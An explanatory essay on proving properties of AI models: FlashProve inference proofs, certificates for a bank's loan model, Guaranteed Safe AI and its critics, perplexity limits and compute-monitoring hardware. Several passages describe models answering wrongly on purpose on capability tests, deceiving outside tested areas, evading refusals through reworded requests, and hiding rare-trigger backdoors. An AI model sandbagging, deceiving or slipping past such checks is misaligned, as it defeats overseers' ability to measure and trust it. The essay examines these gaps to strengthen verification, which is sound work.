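凤凰网's Chinese news report *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) describes several limits of FlashProve that Anthropic states. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, while current models often accept hundreds of thousands. It proves which token a whole-number version of the model ranks highest. Providers normally run a floating-point version and often pick among likely tokens at random, so an honest provider's answer can differ from the proved one. In one example, the floating-point version's output gave a boiling time of seven minutes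 and the whole-number version's gave eight.

A mismatch therefore doesn't prove tampering. A provider could avoid this ambiguity by serving the whole-number model and always choosing its highest-ranked token, but customers might get somewhat worse or more repetitive answers.

The provider also replies immediately and produces the proof later on separate hardware, so a customer may act on a manipulated answer before discovering the manipulation. If an intruder has used the replies to smuggle out secrets, a later proof can't undo the leak.

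The software is another weak point. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound. AI used the Lean description to write fast programs for proving and checking. Nobody has proved that these programs match the description, although the Lean version of the checker gave the same result as the fast one on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that people still have to read the Lean statements to make sure they express what the paper claims. So far, the proof that nothing leaks about the weights covers only single requests, not the batches that make the system fast.

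FlashProve does not yet protect anyone's conversations. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

Some proposed uses of these proofs also invite conclusions that the proofs don't support. A regulator could use them to confirm that a company's processors spent a certain amount of time answering requests, but 凤凰网 points out that the company might be training another model at the same time. Similarly, a developer might prove that a model examined a software patch for a million tokens and reported no flaw, but the patch could still have a flaw that the model missed.

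### Prompts, tools and updates

A valid proof about a model's answer can lead to a wrong conclusion if someone applies it to the wrong case. The essay *proof validity is not statement validity* gives the example of a model that inspects photographs of aircraft turbine blades. A proof that the model classified a blade as worn doesn't establish that the approved version examined a current photograph of the aircraft in question, because the proof might come from a test image or an outdated model.

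In a blog post, Kind divides the problem into four parts. The requested model must run, it must receive the user's input, it must use the user's chosen settings, and its output must reach the user unchanged. A proof like FlashProve's can cover all four, but only if the user knows the complete input and settings.

The complete input often includes text that the customer never sees. Suppose the bank uses a language model to summarise applicants' letters and adds a hidden instruction to treat every gap in employment as a serious risk. The summaries become harsher, even though the weights are the same ones the regulator certified. The bank should commit to such instructions too, and the auditor should test the model with them in place.

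No proof about a model's weights covers the tools, software and people that also affect the final decision. If a bank's model looks up an applicant's credit score from an outside agency, a change in the agency's formula can change the decision even though the weights stay the same. The software around the model might enter income in the wrong currency or raise the score needed for approval, and an employee might overrule the result. To check these parts of the process, the regulator would need the applicant's signed application, a record of everything the model received, and the decision the bank finally sent.

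Updates are easier to deal with. New weights have a new fingerprint, so the old certificates no longer apply, but the regulator doesn't always have to start again. Every mistake of the new model $h'$ is either one that the old model $h$ also makes or a case where the two models disagree. Therefore

$$\mathrm{err}_D(h')\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_D(h)+\Pr_D[h'(x)\ne h(x)].$$

After the bank commits to the new weights, the regulator can draw 10,000 fresh applications from $D$ and ask for proof that the two models disagree on at most 1% of them. By Hoeffding's inequality with a margin of two percentage points, a pair of models that disagrees on more than 3% of all applicants has at most a 0.0007 probability of passing. If the earlier audit limited the old model's error to 9% and the models disagree on at most 3% of applicants, the new model's error is at most 12%. The regulator doesn't need to know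 who repaid for this check, so it doesn't have to wait for the loans to end.

The limit grows with every update, so the bank will eventually need another full audit. The comparison would probably also miss a new backdoor with a rare trigger, since a random sample is unlikely to contain the trigger. Robustness certificates don't carry over, but they take little enough computation that the bank can calculate new ones. For a training proof, the bank can start from the old committed weights and prove only the additional training steps.

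### What each proof supports for the loan model

The table assumes that every proof is valid and that the bank committed to its weights at the right time.

| Proof obtained | The regulator may conclude | The regulator may not conclude | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness in 900 regions | No change within these regions flips the committed model's decision | The decisions are right, or stable elsewhere | An accuracy audit and certificates for more applications |
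| At most 5% mistakes on a public audit set | The error on those loans is at most 5% | The error on new applicants is low | A fresh random sample, drawn after the commitment |
| At most 700 mistakes on 10,000 fresh loans | The error in the sampled population is at most 9%, with a small risk of bad luck | The error will stay low in a recession, or the bank used its own records | Newer loans and a training proof |
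| Similar approval rates on a fresh sample | Approval rates are similar in that population, within a margin | Error rates are equal, or similar people get the same decision | Totals by group and outcome, and individual certificates |
| $h=\mathrm{Train}(S_{\mathrm{train}})$ in zero knowledge | The declared program turned a committed dataset into this model | The data are genuine, or the model is accurate and free of backdoors | Signed and complete records, a short public program, a joint seed and tests of the model |
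| Private training with $\varepsilon=1$ | Replacing one record makes any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from $\delta$ | A customer with ten records has the same protection | One signed record per person |
| Permitted licence labels, with a training proof | The bank trained only on records with permitted labels | The labels are correct | Signatures from the owners of the data |
| Proof of one model output | The committed model gave this output for this input | The input was correct, or the bank followed the output | The signed application and the final decision |

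## Safety properties that have no agreed formula

Every certificate for the loan model starts from a formula that the bank and the regulator can write down. With general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, people often care most about properties that nobody can write as a formula. For example, they want a model to be honest and not to help anyone build a weapon, or they want Anthropic's model Claude to follow its constitution, the document in which the company describes how Claude should act and why.

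A predicate for the first property would have the form

$$\mathrm{Help}(x,h(x))=0\quad\text{for every conversation }x,$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's reply and Help equals 1 if the reply helps someone build a weapon. The scope is easy to define, for example as every text of up to 100,000 tokens. The hard part is Help. A list of forbidden sentences would miss a paraphrase, and a ban on explaining how to grow bacteria would also stop a biology student. Twenty harmless replies can add up to a recipe, so it isn't even enough to judge each reply on its own.

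*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers the similar requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. The paper concludes that a robust formula would need a very detailed model of the world, because the harm depends on facts outside the conversation. People also disagree about whether borderline cases count as harm.

A formula for honesty would have to refer to what the model believes, and beliefs are difficult to extract from a network that researchers do not fully understand. Comparing the model's answers with an encyclopedia measures their accuracy, which is different from honesty. A model that gives the wrong year for a battle may be honestly mistaken, and a model that lists only the attractive features of a loan can mislead a customer without stating anything false.

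Anthropic wrote its constitution in ordinary language, so someone has to interpret it. A regulator could appoint a second AI model as judge and ask for proof that the judge approves at least 99% of 10,000 replies. This condition is precise, but proving it would not rule out violations that the judge misses. Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications of this kind at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 7, where level 7 would cover everything that humans might want in every situation.

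### Substitutes that a developer could prove

In practice, developers and regulators rely on things they can count.

| Property wanted | Provable substitute | How a bad model could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't help build weapons | It refuses at least 99% of a list of dangerous requests | It complies when someone rewords the request |
| Lacks the knowledge to help | It scores below a threshold on an exam in dangerous biology | It answers wrongly on purpose |
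| Is honest | It gives the correct answer to 95% of factual questions | It deceives people about things that aren't in the test |
| Follows its constitution | The developer trained it on the constitution | It learned something else from the training |

A high average refusal rate doesn't rule out a successful attack, because an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 rewordings of a request. A test with 1,000 random rewordings has a 90% chance of finding no dangerous answers, but an attacker who tries 50,000 has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

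A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities is evidence that a model lacks them only if the model performed as well as it could. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes making such tests reliable as a very difficult open problem when a developer may have trained the model to underperform.

Measurable substitutes for a safety property also become less accurate when people rely on them. This is Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If a developer needs a certificate of a 99% refusal rate to sell its model, it will train the model to refuse requests that look like the ones in the test. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that the developer reported the rate correctly.

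### The Guaranteed Safe AI programme

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach they call Guaranteed Safe AI, which aims to prove claims about an AI system's effects rather than about its outputs. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, here a program that produces either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

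For example, suppose an AI model controls the pump of a water tank that holds 100 litres. In the world model, the pump adds up to 5 litres a minute and households use between 0 and 3. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The program checks every command before the pump carries it out, and allows it only if the tank wouldn't overflow even if nobody used any water. With 97 litres in the tank, it allows a command to add 3 litres and blocks a command to add 4. The level therefore never exceeds 100 litres, however people use the water.

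This check doesn't use the AI model's weights, so it works for a model of any size, including large language models, which programs that analyse weights can't yet handle.

The guarantee holds only as long as the world model is right. Rain might get in through a cracked lid, for instance. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each step, a proved property holds in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least

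$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ per minute, this is 94% for an hour but only 24% for a day. Guarantees over short periods are therefore much easier to support. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system should shut down or switch to a safe mode at the end of each period unless someone verifies it again.

### Objections about the world model

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not the physical world. The essay's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. Their proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even failures caused by a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure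 risk to software. By those figures, removing every bug would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

The most serious threats from AI involve living things. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

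*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be true without being exact. The model of the water tank predicts only that people never put water in, not how much they will use. The paper also recommends a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens. If the water rises while the pump is off, the monitor hands control to a simpler, more cautious system.

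The disagreement is then about whether anyone can find limits that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. This is easy for a tank but looks hopeless at present for a chatbot, because a reader might do almost anything with a reply. A world model that allowed for every possible use would force the system to block nearly everything. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that useful limits are feasible "risible", but thinks monitoring is an excellent idea.

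Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker's world model only needs to be good enough for one plan to work, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. The attacker's model could also be hidden in billions of weights, where nobody can check it.

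They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world. A company that tests a chatbot for three months and then releases it assumes that the public will behave much like the testers. A world model at least makes such assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them.

Dickson also criticises the programme for promising failure rates of zero, but a proof that a system overheats with a probability of at most 1% would count as a guarantee too.

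### Objections about the specification

Better world models wouldn't settle what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest several ways forward.

One approach is to specify the behaviour of a whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but a rule for a self-driving car can require it to keep a minimum distance from people. This works because distance has a formula, so it doesn't help with a property like "helpful to a terrorist", which has no formula for either the parts or the whole system.

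A second option is to learn the specification from people's choices. But several explanations may fit the same choices, even with unlimited data. Someone who always picks tea over coffee may love tea or merely dislike coffee, so these choices don't show whether the person would prefer water to tea.

A third approach is to choose narrower goals. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A commenter on Dickson's essay complains that it criticises simulating whole human bodies, when the real proposal was closer to these narrower goals. Such goals are much more realistic, but a synthesiser that blocks a list of known pathogens would still make a new one.

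Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal goal too. This is true, but a developer who trains a model towards a rough goal can test the result and adjust it, whereas a proof that a model meets a rough goal has the same gaps as the goal itself.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Since 2025, AI has made the third part of the programme, the proofs themselves, much less work. In a project that Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced on 22 October 2026, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). For comparison, verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

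One of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Programmers agree on what a memory error is, for example reading data from outside the space the program reserved, so Claude had a clear target.

Dickson doubted that AI would help much with modeling real-world threats before it was too late. AI does now help with proofs about ordinary software. But those proofs are about symbols, which Dickson never disputed, and they don't bring anyone closer to a formula for harm.

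Even for software, the choice of specification matters. A sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that only forbids memory errors. To rule it out, the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. That requirement takes one line, but nobody knows what to write for a program that should summarise a letter fairly. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to produce verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. Secure software would still be valuable because it would make it harder for criminals or an out-of-control AI system to break into other computers.

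### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, leading AI companies began to argue in public about which property of a model to limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. "People remain in control" has no formula, so applying the proposal requires a substitute that does. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which argues for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

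Suppose a test text has $N$ tokens, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th token after reading those before it. Then

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}.$$

$L$, also called log-perplexity, is the average next-token loss over the text, so lower is better. If the model gives every correct token a probability of ½, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

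Developers measure log-perplexity after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, measured on a fixed set of its own computer code. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

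Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. Models would have taken about 11 months to cross that range at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

A developer could prove part of this by using a system such as zkLLMPoT to show that its committed pretrained model has $L\ge0.70$ on texts that the auditor picks. However, the developer would have to show that its model performs badly enough, rather than well as is usual, and bad performance is easy to fake.

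Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.52, so its loss is 0.65. The developer adds a final step that mixes 5% random guessing into every prediction. The probability falls to about 0.494 and the loss rises to 0.705, so the model passes. But it still ranks the same token first each time, and removing the extra step restores the original. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives another example, an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in 200 contains a Z and the model has a loss of 10 on each of those, its average loss rises by 0.05.

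The auditor could forbid particular tricks, but the proof would still cover only the committed weights. It couldn't show that the company has no better model on another computer.

Comparing companies is also hard because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If the first splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,800, their average losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56, and only the first complies with a limit that forbids losses below 0.70. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this. The companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

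Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argues that loss is easy to game when used as a limit and misses much of what makes models capable. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149.

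This objection rules out perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki's post calls for limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and lists advances outside pretraining among the difficulties. Kaplan's point about incentives is harder to answer. If a limit applies only to pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computation because it also reflects better training methods. If a company learns to train the same model with half the computation, a computation limit would let it train a more capable model, but a perplexity limit would not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment that makes a similar point and considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. Larsen and colleagues also think a perplexity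 limit would be good, but less good than other proposals.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first two are more relevant to human control than perplexity is, but much harder to define. If a researcher has an idea and an AI agent writes the code, runs the experiment and drafts the report, somebody has to decide what share of the work AI did. Anthropic therefore plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Their judgement could be more informative than a proof of a loss value, but other companies and governments would have to trust it.

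### Rules about how developers train models

Lawmakers can avoid defining harm by regulating the training process instead. The European AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of $10^{25}$ training operations for general-purpose models.

Petrie and colleagues propose hardware that could check such rules. They would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which monitors all the data and instructions going in and out of the chip and signs statements about them. These second processors could combine their records across a data centre into one statement, such as "this model took fewer than $10^{25}$ operations to train", without revealing the exact number. If someone opened a case, the device would erase its secret keys. The device could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities.

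Nobody has built the complete system. Petrie and colleagues expect that making it secure enough for rival governments to rely on could take several years. The system also couldn't detect a training run on chips without the extra processor.

Even a perfect record of a model's training doesn't show how the model will behave. Training a model on textbooks can take the same number of operations as training one on instructions for cyberattacks. A rule requiring developers to use an approved training method would help only if somebody had found out which methods produce safer models. Petrie and colleagues add that the hardware can't detect what people do with the results. If a model searches a program for security flaws, the chip performs the same calculations whether the user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them.

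Training computation is also an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that existing thresholds don't count the computation a model uses when it answers. An ability that takes $10^{26}$ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only $10^{24}$ in one that reasons at length or tries many answers, which would put the second model well below the European threshold. Ansari still considers the threshold useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

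### The European duties for high-risk systems

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as the loan model, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but it gives no figures. Providers must declare the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Under the same article, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

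These duties were to apply to credit scoring from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates.

For the loan model, the delay leaves time to turn "appropriate" into predicates. Regulators would have to choose a maximum error rate and a population of applicants for accuracy, and a radius and a distance measure for robustness. If nobody sets these before December 2027, each bank will have to choose its own, and two banks could both declare an accuracy of 95% after testing their models on very different borrowers.
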